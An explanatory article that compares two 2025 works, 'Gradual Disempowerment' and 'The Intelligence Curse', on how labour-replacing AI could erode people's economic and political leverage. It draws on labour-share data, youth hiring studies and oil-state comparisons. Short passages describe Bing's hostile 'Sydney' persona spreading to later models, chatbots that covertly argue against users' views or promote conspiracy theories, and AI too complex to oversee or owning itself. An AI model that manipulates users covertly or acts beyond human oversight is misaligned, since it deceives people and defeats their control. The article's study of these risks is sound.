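# Gradual Disempowerment and "The Intelligence Curse": two accounts of how AI could cost people their economic and political leverage

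## The two works and the argument they share

"Gradual disempowerment" and "the intelligence curse" are closely related accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) could take away ordinary people's say over the economy and the state. Both appeared in early 2025. They start from the claim that governments and companies treat ordinary people tolerably well largely because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. AI that could do the work would remove much of that need. Both accounts warn that this could lead to disempowerment, meaning that people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. Most earlier writing on catastrophic risk from AI dealt instead with people who misuse the technology or with AI systems that turn against their makers.

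### Authors, dates and debts

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) mainly for people who work on AI safety and governance. Jan Kulveit was at the ACS research group at Charles University in Prague, and Raymond Douglas was at Telic Research. Their co-authors were Nora Ammann (ACS and Britain's Advanced Research + Invention Agency), Deger Turan (the AI Objectives Institute and the forecasting site Metaculus), David Krueger (Mila and the University of Montreal) and David Duvenaud (the University of Toronto). The January 2025 paper follows academic conventions, with six numbered claims, a survey of related work and about seventy references. In July the same six people published an eleven-page version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

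Drago and Laine (2025) wrote *The Intelligence Curse* for a wider public. They published the seven-chapter series on its own website in April 2025, with footnotes and hyperlinks instead of a bibliography. The last chapter gives instructions to officials, think-tank staff, employees of AI companies, venture capitalists and ambitious young people, and ends with "Get to work." In a thread under the series' forum announcement, one of the two told a critic that the regulars of LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, were not the main audience. Luke Drago is a co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, according to the notes to the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025). Rudolf Laine blogs as L Rudolf L.

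The April series reworked two pieces published about four months earlier. On 28 December 2024 Laine, writing as L Rudolf L (2024), argued in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that AI would make money and machines far more powerful relative to human effort. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) Drago's first post under the title "The Intelligence Curse" followed within days, and readers were discussing it by 4 January 2025. Drago recalled on the Limitless Podcast that the two men worked in the same building. He had noticed a likeness between AI and oil wealth while Laine was separately drafting the essay on capital. Neither early piece offered a remedy, and the two men spent the next three or four months looking for one.

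Drago and Laine link to "Gradual Disempowerment" several times and credit Kulveit and Douglas with the idea of digital advocates, AI systems that would represent citizens' views to policymakers. They also thank Duvenaud for reviewing drafts and for helping with a phrase important to their argument, which is that they want to prolong the period in which humans are "needed to meet the needs of powerful actors". "Gradual Disempowerment" has no entry for Drago or Laine in its reference list. Kulveit and colleagues could have cited Drago's post, since they were still consulting web pages on 23 January, well after people had begun reading it, but the missing citation does not show whether they had read it themselves.

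Both works also cite much of the same literature, including *Anarchy as Architect*, by MacInnes and co-authors, on how competition shapes states; Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's economic model of wages under automation; Andrew Critch's forecast that automated industries could end up sustaining a non-human economy and killing off humanity; and research on rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxing their citizens' work. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the two works were independent. The dates suggest that people reached the core idea by more than one route that winter, but by April the series' writers were in conversation with one of the paper's writers.

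### Why being needed matters

Drago and Laine use "powerful actors" to mean states, companies and bureaucracies with enough resources to shape society. They give two reasons why these actors look after people. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they affect whether the powerful stay in power, by voting or threatening revolt.

Kulveit and colleagues go further into the history, following the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that states became more responsive because they depended on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. States had a reason to build schools if they wanted a skilled workforce, and to extend political rights if they wanted a motivated army. Everyday government also depends on cooperation. Most people pay their taxes and obey the law without being forced to, and even a totalitarian regime needs people to staff its police.

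People whose work is needed have leverage because they can withhold it. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse orders, and programmers can leave for rival firms. Drago and Laine cite the risk of programmers leaving to explain why some Silicon Valley companies do their employees' laundry. L Rudolf L mentions a less confrontational kind of leverage, in which citizens can credibly tell a government that investing in them will make the country stronger in ten years.

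Kulveit and colleagues call an economy, a culture or a state "aligned" to the degree that it produces what people want. The alignment is explicit when it comes from deliberate acts such as voting, and implicit when it comes from the system's need for human work and cooperation. They suspect that much of the alignment is implicit, and that people overlook the implicit kind because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

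Labour-replacing AI would take away people's leverage. Laine uses the term for AI that does most paid human work better, faster or more cheaply than people do, so that human work no longer fetches a meaningful price. Earlier machines did much less. A calculator took over arithmetic, but a person still decided what to calculate. A laptop made an analyst more productive but could not do the analyst's job. Both works expect AI to take over the decisions as well.

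Drago and Laine rely here on Korinek and Suh, whose main scenario has wages rising for a time as machines take over tasks, then collapsing before every task is automated. This result depends on how far automation goes. Drago and Laine also note a variant in which machines never take over some fraction of tasks, and wages fall sharply but later recover. The argument would therefore be considerably weaker if some work always required people. Neither text can settle how much such work there might be, which is an empirical question.

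The next step in the argument is that competition pushes firms and states to replace people with AI. A firm that keeps its human staff out of loyalty pays more for worse results and loses customers to firms that switch to AI. A state that insists on human soldiers and officials risks falling behind a rival that doesn't. *Anarchy as Architect* states the general principle in a line that Kulveit and colleagues quote: "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." The argument depends heavily on this step, because without competitive pressure a well-meaning government could go on looking after people it no longer needed, and a chief executive could keep employees on out of decency. Governments also have a better chance of blocking this step than any other, if they can agree with their rivals on limits and keep to them.

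In both accounts, people could lose their leverage without any AI system rebelling. A manager who stops hiring because software is cheaper and a finance ministry that courts whoever pays the most tax are both acting sensibly by the standards of their jobs.

Both works therefore deny that alignment, the usual technical goal of AI safety, would be enough. Researchers generally use the term to mean getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Even if they solved that problem completely, a company whose AI accountants do exactly as management asks would still no longer employ human accountants. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can lose influence over a whole society even while every individual AI system follows its instructions. Drago and Laine are concerned with who gives the instructions. An AI that is faithful to its owner makes the owner more powerful, and the owner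 may no longer need anyone else. Neither work concludes that alignment research is wasted. Drago and Laine want more of it, partly because a disaster caused by a rogue AI would give governments a reason to concentrate control of the technology in a few hands.

### An illustration: paying for schools

An example with invented numbers illustrates the fiscal part of the argument. Suppose schooling costs a state 10,000 per pupil and raises each pupil's lifetime taxable earnings by 50,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the state gets back 15,000, a profit of 5,000. If automation cuts the earnings gain to 10,000, the state gets back 3,000 and loses 7,000 per pupil.

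Schooling pays for itself, on this reckoning, whenever

tax rate × gain in earnings > cost of schooling,

which here requires an earnings gain of more than about 33,300. So the state begins to lose money when the gain has fallen by a third, long before AI has made education worthless to the pupil. Nor can it tax its way out. Once the gain is down to 10,000, the state would have to take all of it just to break even.

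The example leaves out a great deal. Parents vote, and a government that closed the schools would probably lose office whatever the treasury calculated. Rich democracies already spend heavily on pensioners, though they can expect very little from pensioners' future work. The example also omits the decades between the spending and the return, and every reason for educating children other than revenue. Most importantly, it covers the state's incentive to pay for schools but not its ability to do so. A state that taxed thriving AI companies might afford better schools than any today. The history is complicated too. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan on the link between mass schooling and the state's dependence on its people, but Paglayan traces many school systems to rulers who wanted obedience after violent conflict, which is different from needing skilled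 taxpayers.

One of the main questions in judging the argument is how much protection the vote would give by itself. L Rudolf L calls democracy the best thing people have going for them, but adds that only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have always had reasons besides elections to keep citizens content. State support for pensioners is evidence against this account, but it is not decisive, because a state that supports the old still needs their children's work. Oil-rich states are a better test, and their record is mixed.

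### What the labour share can test

If institutions depend on human work today, workers should receive a large part of national income. Economists call the part paid for work the labour share; the rest goes to the owners of land, buildings, machines and companies. Kulveit and colleagues say the labour share has been around 60% of US gross domestic product (GDP) for over a century. They cite the economist Nicholas Kaldor, who listed the share's stability among the basic regularities of economic growth, and the Penn World Table, a data set that starts in 1950 and so doesn't cover the whole period.

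In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, it comes up as a surprise that the share stayed that high through the industrial revolution and all the automation since. Kulveit and colleagues take the figure as evidence of how much the economy has relied on people. A sceptic can cite the same figure as evidence that machines have often taken over tasks without driving human work out of the economy. To answer the sceptic, one has to believe that AI differs in kind from earlier machines, and a century of stable shares can't show whether it does.

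A narrower American measure gives a lower figure. In recent years, employees' pay and benefits have made up slightly more than half of gross domestic income. The share was clearly higher for much of the later twentieth century and peaked around 1970.

Recent values are lower than earlier ones within the same series, so the decline is real, but the gap between this figure and the 60% does not measure it. The Penn World Table includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work, which employee compensation leaves out. The denominators also differ, but this matters less because gross domestic income, which adds up the incomes that production generates, should equal GDP, which is usually measured by adding up spending, apart from measurement errors.

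Its cause is harder to identify. AI may have held down wages or hiring lately, but the decline began decades before today's systems existed. The share also falls when companies gain the power to charge higher prices, when unions weaken, when production moves abroad or when employees become self-employed. Higher import duties lower it too, because they count towards gross domestic income but nobody receives them as pay. AI can also lower the share without replacing any workers, because gross income includes the money that firms must set aside as their equipment wears out, and a boom in data centres full of short-lived chips increases that amount.

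Even if we knew why the labour share had fallen, we would need to interpret the fall carefully, because the share measures how much people are paid, not how much they are needed. Power grid operators earn a tiny fraction of national income, but a strike by them could stop the country. Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking the labour share, but they also want statisticians to report an AI share of GDP, separate from labour and capital. Employees in the United States still receive about half of national income, so the economy is a long way from being able to do without them.

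## Gradual Disempowerment: losing influence over the economy, culture and the state

Paid work is one way people keep institutions serving them. They also do this by spending money, voting, staffing police forces, interpreting laws and deciding which songs, recipes and political ideas to pass on. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could take over much of this too, and that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture at about the same time.

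### The six claims

The argument has six steps:

1. Large systems such as governments and markets shape everyone's future. At present they produce outcomes that people broadly want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them in line: explicit acts such as voting, and their implicit reliance on human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both of these weaken.
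4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make trouble in the others worse.
6. If the systems drift far enough, especially together, people will probably end up disempowered, perhaps so badly that they cannot feed themselves.

The line between explicit and implicit influence isn't sharp. Kulveit and colleagues list consumer choice among the explicit acts, but later treat most consumer behaviour as implicit. The difference seems to be purpose. Someone who boycotts a coffee brand wants the company to change, while someone who buys a coffee just wants coffee, even though a million such purchases direct the work of farmers, shippers and baristas. Both kinds of influence need money, since a boycott puts little pressure on a company if the people boycotting it have little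 left to spend. This is why the third claim covers both.

The fourth claim would hold even if everyone kept their job. A company that profits from addictive apps already has a reason to make them more addictive, and AI would help it do so. The sixth claim is the boldest. The paper supports it by describing how such an outcome could come about, but does not estimate how likely it is.

### The economy

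*Gradual Disempowerment* gives several reasons why firms would hand work over to AI. Competition would push them to delegate authority as well as tasks, because a company that makes a manager check every AI decision about suppliers or investments will be slower than one that doesn't. AI is also easy to copy. Training an engineer takes years and produces one engineer, whereas a company can run another copy of an AI system for the price of the computing. Finally, employers owe their human staff minimum wages, safe conditions and social contributions, but have no such obligations to AI systems. The paper calls this a "regulatory vacuum", which is too strong, since the European Union adopted a law on AI in 2024, though that law does not impose payroll taxes on AI systems.

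The remaining reason can apply before the AI works. If students expect AI to read X-rays, fewer of them will train as radiologists, and hospitals will later need the AI because they cannot find enough radiologists.

People who lose wages also spend less. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and most consumers earn their money by working. If their share of spending shrinks, businesses have less reason to make what they want.

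Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may still live well on dividends or state payments, but nearly all economic activity comes to serve AI operations and people have little say over it. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers stop making things that few people can afford. Housing might be unaffordable even if entertainment were almost free.

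However, if every AI system has a human owner, these businesses would be bidding on their owners' behalf, and the result would be extreme inequality among people, not a loss of influence by all of them. Gradual Disempowerment argues that AI labour will be too fast and complex for people to oversee, and that some AI systems may in effect own themselves. Both are possible, but the paper covers them in only a few sentences, even though its claim that humanity as a whole loses out depends heavily on them.

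### The state

According to the paper, states depend on their security forces and the people who run the legal system, as well as on taxes. A government that mistreats the families its soldiers come from risks a coup, or an army that stands aside while others overthrow it. Soldiers may also refuse to fire on a crowd that could include their relatives, and replacing them with autonomous weapons would remove that restraint. With good enough surveillance, a state could also predict protests and stop them before they began.

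People also write, interpret and enforce the law, and they use discretion when they do. If AI systems took over the drafting and much of the judging, the law could become so complicated that citizens would need AI to tell them what it required.

Governments have motives for automating besides rivalry with other states. Machines get through paperwork faster than people, and AI officials, if the government can control them, do not take bribes or build independent power bases. Early results such as less crime and better public services might well be popular. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and even what the existing law was. Under absolute disempowerment, the state would treat people as a nuisance or a security risk.

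### Culture

"Gradual Disempowerment" also examines culture, which it defines broadly to include beliefs, habits and values as well as art and media. "The Intelligence Curse" has no equivalent analysis. Kulveit and colleagues borrow their approach from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study culture as an evolutionary process. Ideas compete to spread, somewhat as genes do, although people can also steer them deliberately through schools, criticism and moderation. Some ideas spread because they help the people who hold them, as a good recipe does, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses.

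Either kind has so far needed people to believe it, practise it and pass it on. This has set a rough limit on how harmful ideas could become, because a sect that starves its members dies out, and a society in the grip of a ruinous ideology tends to lose out to its neighbours. The limit is very loose. Ideologies have driven people to suicide and genocide, as the paper acknowledges, and a regime can kill many people before it collapses.

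AI could remove this limit. AI systems already help people write, draw and compose, and they increasingly take part in conversations. Once they create, select and pass on ideas, an idea can flourish because it is easy for models to represent or reproduce. An ideology that ruined its human followers could survive as long as machines kept spreading it.

People would often have good reasons to let AI into their culture. An AI companion can offer unlimited patience and affection, which few people can count on from their friends. AI-made stories and songs are cheap, and companies can tailor them to each person. As more of culture came to run through AI, opting out would become harder. Gradual Disempowerment compares this to needing a lawyer to deal with the legal system. AI would also speed up the search for ideas that capture people's attention. Companies already test which posts keep users engaged,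 and with AI they could run vastly more tests. The same methods could produce more compelling conspiracy theories faster than people learned to resist them, given that society took decades to become wary of spam and addictive social media.

Human culture might thrive in some ways while losing influence. "Gradual Disempowerment" compares this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal in the states where they live.

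The extreme version of the cultural argument is incomplete, because the worst cultural outcomes presuppose some of the worst economic ones. Machines need electricity and chips, and as long as people pay for them, ideas stored in machines still depend indirectly on people. If an ideology killed off the customers, the servers would eventually shut down too. That dependence ends completely only if an automated economy can already maintain the machines. Milder harms are possible without such an economy. For example, people could pay for years for AI companions that they would be better off without.

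It would also be hard to tell whether a culture had become misaligned. Kulveit and colleagues define alignment by what people want, but culture shapes what people want. People who grow up with AI friends may prefer them, and a society full of AI friends would then count as aligned. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in a footnote but reply that one can still ask how a culture affects people's welfare. That seems right, but people disagree far more about welfare than about wages.

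The paper's one worked example is "Sydney", a personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Sydney was volatile, defensive about its identity and sometimes hostile. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the accounts entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, would behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. AI companies now usually adjust their products to prevent such behaviour.

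The case shows little more than that a pattern can spread from one model to another through the internet. People did most of the spreading, because they found Sydney funny or alarming. Models can also imitate Sherlock Holmes after a few lines of prompting, even though he didn't spread because he suited machines. Evidence for the paper's mechanism would have to show that some patterns spread among models much more than equally famous human inventions do. Kulveit and his co-authors themselves call the actual harms small.

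### How repairs can shift the burden

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a healthy state would rein in an economy that had stopped serving people, or that a healthy culture would rein in the state. One reason is that systems can influence each other against human interests as well as for them. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. Another reason is that the incentives to adopt AI act on companies, governments and individuals alike, so no system is likely to stay healthy for long enough to correct the others.

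Restoring people's incomes can still leave them with less influence over the state. Suppose AI has taken most jobs, and the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can buy food again and shops have customers. But the state no longer depends on its citizens, so it has lost one of its main reasons to treat them well. They can't put pressure on it by withholding taxes or work, while it can cut the payments they live on. The state does depend on AI companies for revenue, which gives it a strong reason to listen to them.

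This is a good argument against treating redistribution as a complete answer. It does not show that redistribution makes things worse, since without the payment people would have neither income nor leverage. Voters who all rely on the same payment would also share a strong interest in defending it.

Other remedies have similar problems. A state that regulates AI-made culture gains power over what its citizens hear, and giving voters more control over the state makes it more vulnerable to any influence AI has had on their opinions.

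### More than a story about incentives?

Laine called the two accounts "not equivalent" in a comment on *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), a forum post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He expected Kulveit and his co-authors to see gradual disempowerment as the broader category because it includes subtle cultural misalignment, which he agreed was important. He described the intelligence curse as covering the effects of economic, military and political incentives, and would even count a coup carried out with AI as a sudden case of it.

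Douglas has also complained that some readers took the paper to claim mainly that competition will become much more dangerous to people after AGI. He thinks this misses part of the problem, because societies already contain patterns that gain influence even without rivals. Some technologies, such as certain drugs, also lead people to harm themselves without giving anyone a competitive edge. Readers who see only competition may conclude that ending it would be enough to solve the problem.

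If a world government stopped firms and states from competing, the pressure to replace workers would ease greatly, but officials would still find obedient machines convenient, and people might still prefer a flattering chatbot to their neighbours. So Douglas has a point, but the reading he objects to is understandable, because the paper's summary warns that decision-makers who resist the pressure to use AI will eventually be replaced by those who don't.

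Greenblatt told Douglas that he could not form a coherent model of gradual disempowerment that matched the paper's claims, though he said he might be missing something. In his own post, he doubted that this kind of risk would disempower all humans but found it quite plausible that a smaller group would end up with much more of the power. Incentives easily explain why such a group would stop needing everyone else. The paper's claim that the group's members would lose control too depends on either machines they cannot supervise or a culture that changes what they want. Neither explanation is nearly as well developed as the argument about wages and taxes.

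Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, raises a different objection. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* treats technology as the main driver of history, considers only feedback that makes matters worse, and depicts society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks people would fight back, as did the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812. He notes that the workers AI threatens today are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He also expects countries to diverge, because the United States, China and the European Union regulate AI so differently. He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which people's expectations of advanced AI become powerful enough to redirect its development, possibly before the technology arrives.

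The charge about feedback is a little unfair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest, regulation and redistribution, and give reasons why each might fail. They also consider countries that hold back from automating, and worry that the most automated countries would become the most powerful. But they say very little about organised resistance in the years before automation is complete, when strikes would still be disruptive. By their own theory, that is when people have the most bargaining power. It is unclear from history whether such resistance would succeed, and Jedlička says that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. He accepts that events could unfold as the paper describes for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

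### Evidence from chatbots and opinion

Of the paper's arguments, the cultural one most needs evidence, and the closest experiments are about persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

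This eases the fear that a company could quietly change its users' politics. Chatbots argue well, but they cannot make people engage with their arguments. When one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of those it targeted replied (Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). The effect of open persuasion also fades. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI moved people's views by 12.9 points immediately after a conversation, but by only 1.9 points when they contacted the same people again in September.

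The covert experiment reveals much less about cultural drift. Its comparison group also used a chatbot, so any change that chatbots produce in all their users would not show up as a difference between the groups. The drift that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes also doesn't require anyone to argue for anything. It could come from years of reading what AI writes and confiding in AI companions, and people who seek out a companion are already giving it their attention. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) also counts building relationships, shaping preferences and discovering new ideologies as persuasion, and an eight-week test of views on one policy measures none of them.

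*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on whether people spread ideas they get from AI. AI models argued for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and the truth had no consistent advantage, although telling the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting the theories. Participants also wrote mock social media posts. Conversations against the theory greatly improved these posts, while conversations in its favour had little effect on them. People who had become more inclined to believe a conspiracy theory therefore seem not to have passed much of it on, but this would not limit an AI system that wrote the posts itself.

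## The Intelligence Curse: when states and companies stop needing people

Drago and Laine base their prediction on incentives, starting with those inside a single company. It could come true without anyone's beliefs changing. They expect companies to replace their staff with AI, money to become a surer route to power than talent or effort, and governments that depend on AI companies for revenue to lose their reason to invest in citizens. They call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, which is the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth, more poverty and worse institutions than countries with more varied economies.

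### Pyramid replacement

A large office-based company is typically a pyramid, with many junior employees, fewer managers and a handful of executives. Every year it hires graduates into the junior jobs, where they do the simplest work while learning how the company operates. Drago and Laine predict that AI will replace employees at every level, from the bottom up, a process they call pyramid replacement. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's tasks 20% faster and 10% better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs.

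Most companies would at first hire fewer graduates rather than sack their juniors, because the new system would still have faults and mass dismissals look bad. The number of juniors would fall as people were promoted or left. As AI improved, entry-level hiring would stop. Managers would supervise more AI systems than people, and many companies would wait for a recession or a bad quarter before announcing layoffs. Later systems would take over management too, until only the top executives remained. In the sixth and last stage, the boards of a few companies would decide that AI made better strategic decisions than the executives, and those companies would have no human staff.

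Drago and Laine call this last stage their most speculative. They think taste, local knowledge and long-range planning might keep human chief executives ahead of AI for years. They also expect software engineers to lose their jobs sooner than equally senior colleagues whose work is harder to check. Regulation, unions, sceptical managers or a lack of competition could slow the process. The model is meant for medium-sized and large white-collar firms. Small businesses have less clearly defined junior jobs, and automating most physical work would require better robots.

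The model also barely accounts for demand. If AI lets one analyst do the work of ten, a bank that wants the same number of reports needs far fewer analysts. But if reports become much cheaper, its clients may order many more of them.

### What has happened to young workers

The most detailed evidence comes from the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed jobs about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).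 The gap was 15% in July 2025.

This closely resembles the first stage of pyramid replacement. Companies mainly hired fewer young people rather than losing more of those they already had, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The declines occurred mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist their own work. ADP's sample also leans towards larger firms, the kind the model describes. Drago and Laine published their prediction before the first version of the study appeared, but the decline had already begun.

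It is less clear that AI caused it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive and note that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data. But the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

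There is also little sign yet that replacement is moving up the pyramid. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%. Experienced workers did particularly well in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and can't easily write down. Drago discussed tacit knowledge as a barrier to automation on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2025. Tacit knowledge may not protect a profession forever, since companies that stop training juniors will eventually run short of experienced staff.

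In October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in the Banque de France's *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people in France has also fallen more in occupations exposed to generative AI. But fewer contracts ended too, and firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment. The early stages of pyramid replacement depend on companies not replacing people who leave. If fewer people leave, a company can cut hiring without shrinking.

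The Canadian figures fit the model worst. Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The agency compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. Among workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the more exposed jobs. However, the age group includes teenagers working in shops, so the figures could hide a problem for new graduates.

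Young people are finding it harder to get hired in all three countries. Only the American and French data point towards AI, and neither shows that it is the cause. A better test of pyramid replacement would be whether the American gap spreads to people in their thirties, and whether companies that use a lot of AI lay off more staff in the next recession.

### What money can buy

Replacing staff with AI would also change what money can do. Today a rich investor can buy a factory fairly easily but has trouble hiring talented people. It is hard to recognise a brilliant engineer without being a good one, so investors compete for the few people with proven records. Some of the most gifted people are also hard to hire at any price, because they care more about their own projects. This is why investors with billions of dollars still bet on a handful of founders.

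Drago and Laine argue that AI would remove these obstacles. Because copies of an AI system are identical, a company could test one to learn what the rest could do, and it could assign them to dull work as readily as to interesting work. Anyone with enough money could therefore buy results, and people without money would lose their best chance of gaining power. A venture capital fund might launch hundreds of companies run by AI without having to find founders. AI would outdo human scientists, and a new Keynes or John Stuart Mill would struggle to stand out among all the ideologies written by AI. Politics might be one of the least affected careers, because most people probably want human politicians.

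Existing wealth would then turn into lasting power. Drago and Laine cite *The Great Leveler*, which attributes past large reductions in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. They doubt that governments competing for AI investment would choose to redistribute wealth on that scale. In their best case, the future resembles a richer, more unequal Norway, where everyone lives comfortably but a family's standing depends on what it owned or did before AGI. In a worse case, AI trillionaires become a permanent aristocracy.

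This argument is more convincing about the gap between rich and poor than about whether people's positions would become permanent. If every investor can buy the same AI, it gives none of them an advantage over the others. Profits would go to whoever controlled things that remained scarce, such as chips, energy and land, and an investor who bet on the wrong ones could still lose a fortune. People who start with nothing might lose the chance to move up, while rankings among the rich kept changing.

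### Testing the comparison with oil

Drago and Laine use oil states to predict how governments would behave. A state that relies on oil revenue earns little extra by educating its people, and they expect the same of a state that relies on revenue from AI companies.

Drago and Laine's example of the Democratic Republic of Congo is weak. The country has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But untapped minerals have not brought the government any money, and in the passage they quote, the World Bank blames conflict, instability and authoritarian rule.

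Drago and Laine take a much better comparison, between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocrat for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period, and most people remained in abject poverty. Child mortality includes infant deaths, so the gap in 2010 would be at least as large if both countries were compared on the same measure.

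Resource income alone therefore doesn't determine how a government treats its people. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers want first to stay in power, and then to keep as much of the money as they can. Rulers who feel safe share it with a small circle, while those who fear a revolt spend it on public services to keep people content, as the rulers of Oman and most of the other Gulf monarchies did.

Drago and Laine give three reasons why fear of revolt would not protect people from the intelligence curse. Rulers would still have an incentive to neglect their people, even if fear held them back. A regime that had bought off its opponents could go back to repressing them. And with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones, a state could detect nearly every threat and defeat an armed uprising. The last reason is the strongest. Concessions can last a long time, as in Oman, where conditions improved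 for almost forty years. But Eibl and Hertog's theory suggests that rulers who no longer have any reason to fear their people will behave more like the ruler of Equatorial Guinea.

Norway is the most hopeful case. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and the country ranks second in the world on the United Nations' Human Development Index. But when Norway found oil, it already had a stable democracy, working courts, a critical press and a capable civil service with little corruption. In a study that Drago and Laine cite, Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not. A poor autocracy can't acquire such institutions in the few years before AI transforms its economy.

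This is more encouraging for today's rich democracies than Drago and Laine allow, because countries like Canada and Germany wouldn't have to build a democracy from nothing. Drago and Laine stress that few countries are as well governed as Norway and that freedom has declined worldwide for 19 years in a row. The greater difficulty is that oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue. Norway has shown that a good government can share a windfall, but its state has always needed people who work and pay taxes.

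### A warning sign in the tax figures

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, company taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's state revenue, and mining about a third of Congo's. If rich countries come to rely on AI companies for revenue the way these two rely on oil and mining, the intelligence curse is under way.

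The share of government revenue that comes from AI would be a useful sign of how much a state depends on its workers, but a poor guide to how well it treats them. Norway and Congo get similar shares of their revenue from resources, yet living standards are far higher in Norway. The share from AI could also rise for a good reason, such as a government taxing AI companies heavily to pay for hospitals. And it could stay low despite an intelligence curse if AI companies moved their profits abroad or persuaded governments not to tax them.

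### Where AI differs from oil

Oil runs out, so even an oil state has some reason to prepare its people for other work. Saudi Arabia, for example, has a plan to diversify its economy, Vision 2030, and has tried to reform its treatment of women at the same time. AI does not run out, and it keeps improving. An oil state also needs people to staff its ministries and army, and AI could eventually replace them too. For these reasons, Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse.

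Oil states also need customers, most of them abroad, and many of those customers ultimately get their money from wages. It is less obvious who would buy an automated economy's products if few people earned anything. Drago and Laine answer that governments, companies and very rich people would trade with one another in land, energy, computing power and robots. A government might want to secure its territory, and a billionaire might want to colonise Mars. Such an economy could keep growing while producing very little for anyone else.

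AI also differs from oil in a more hopeful way. It could make teaching and medicine so cheap that even a fairly indifferent government would provide them. Drago and Laine accept that wealth and technology are among the reasons states now treat people better, and that AI will help a lot with both.

The comparison also fits some countries badly. Most countries have no leading AI company. If their citizens lost their jobs to foreign AI systems, their governments would lose income tax revenue without gaining a new industry to tax. Such a government might want to help its people but be unable to afford it. Drago and Laine worry that the world could turn into a caste system based on country of birth, with even less migration than today because rich countries would no longer need foreign workers.

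### Who would hold power at the end?

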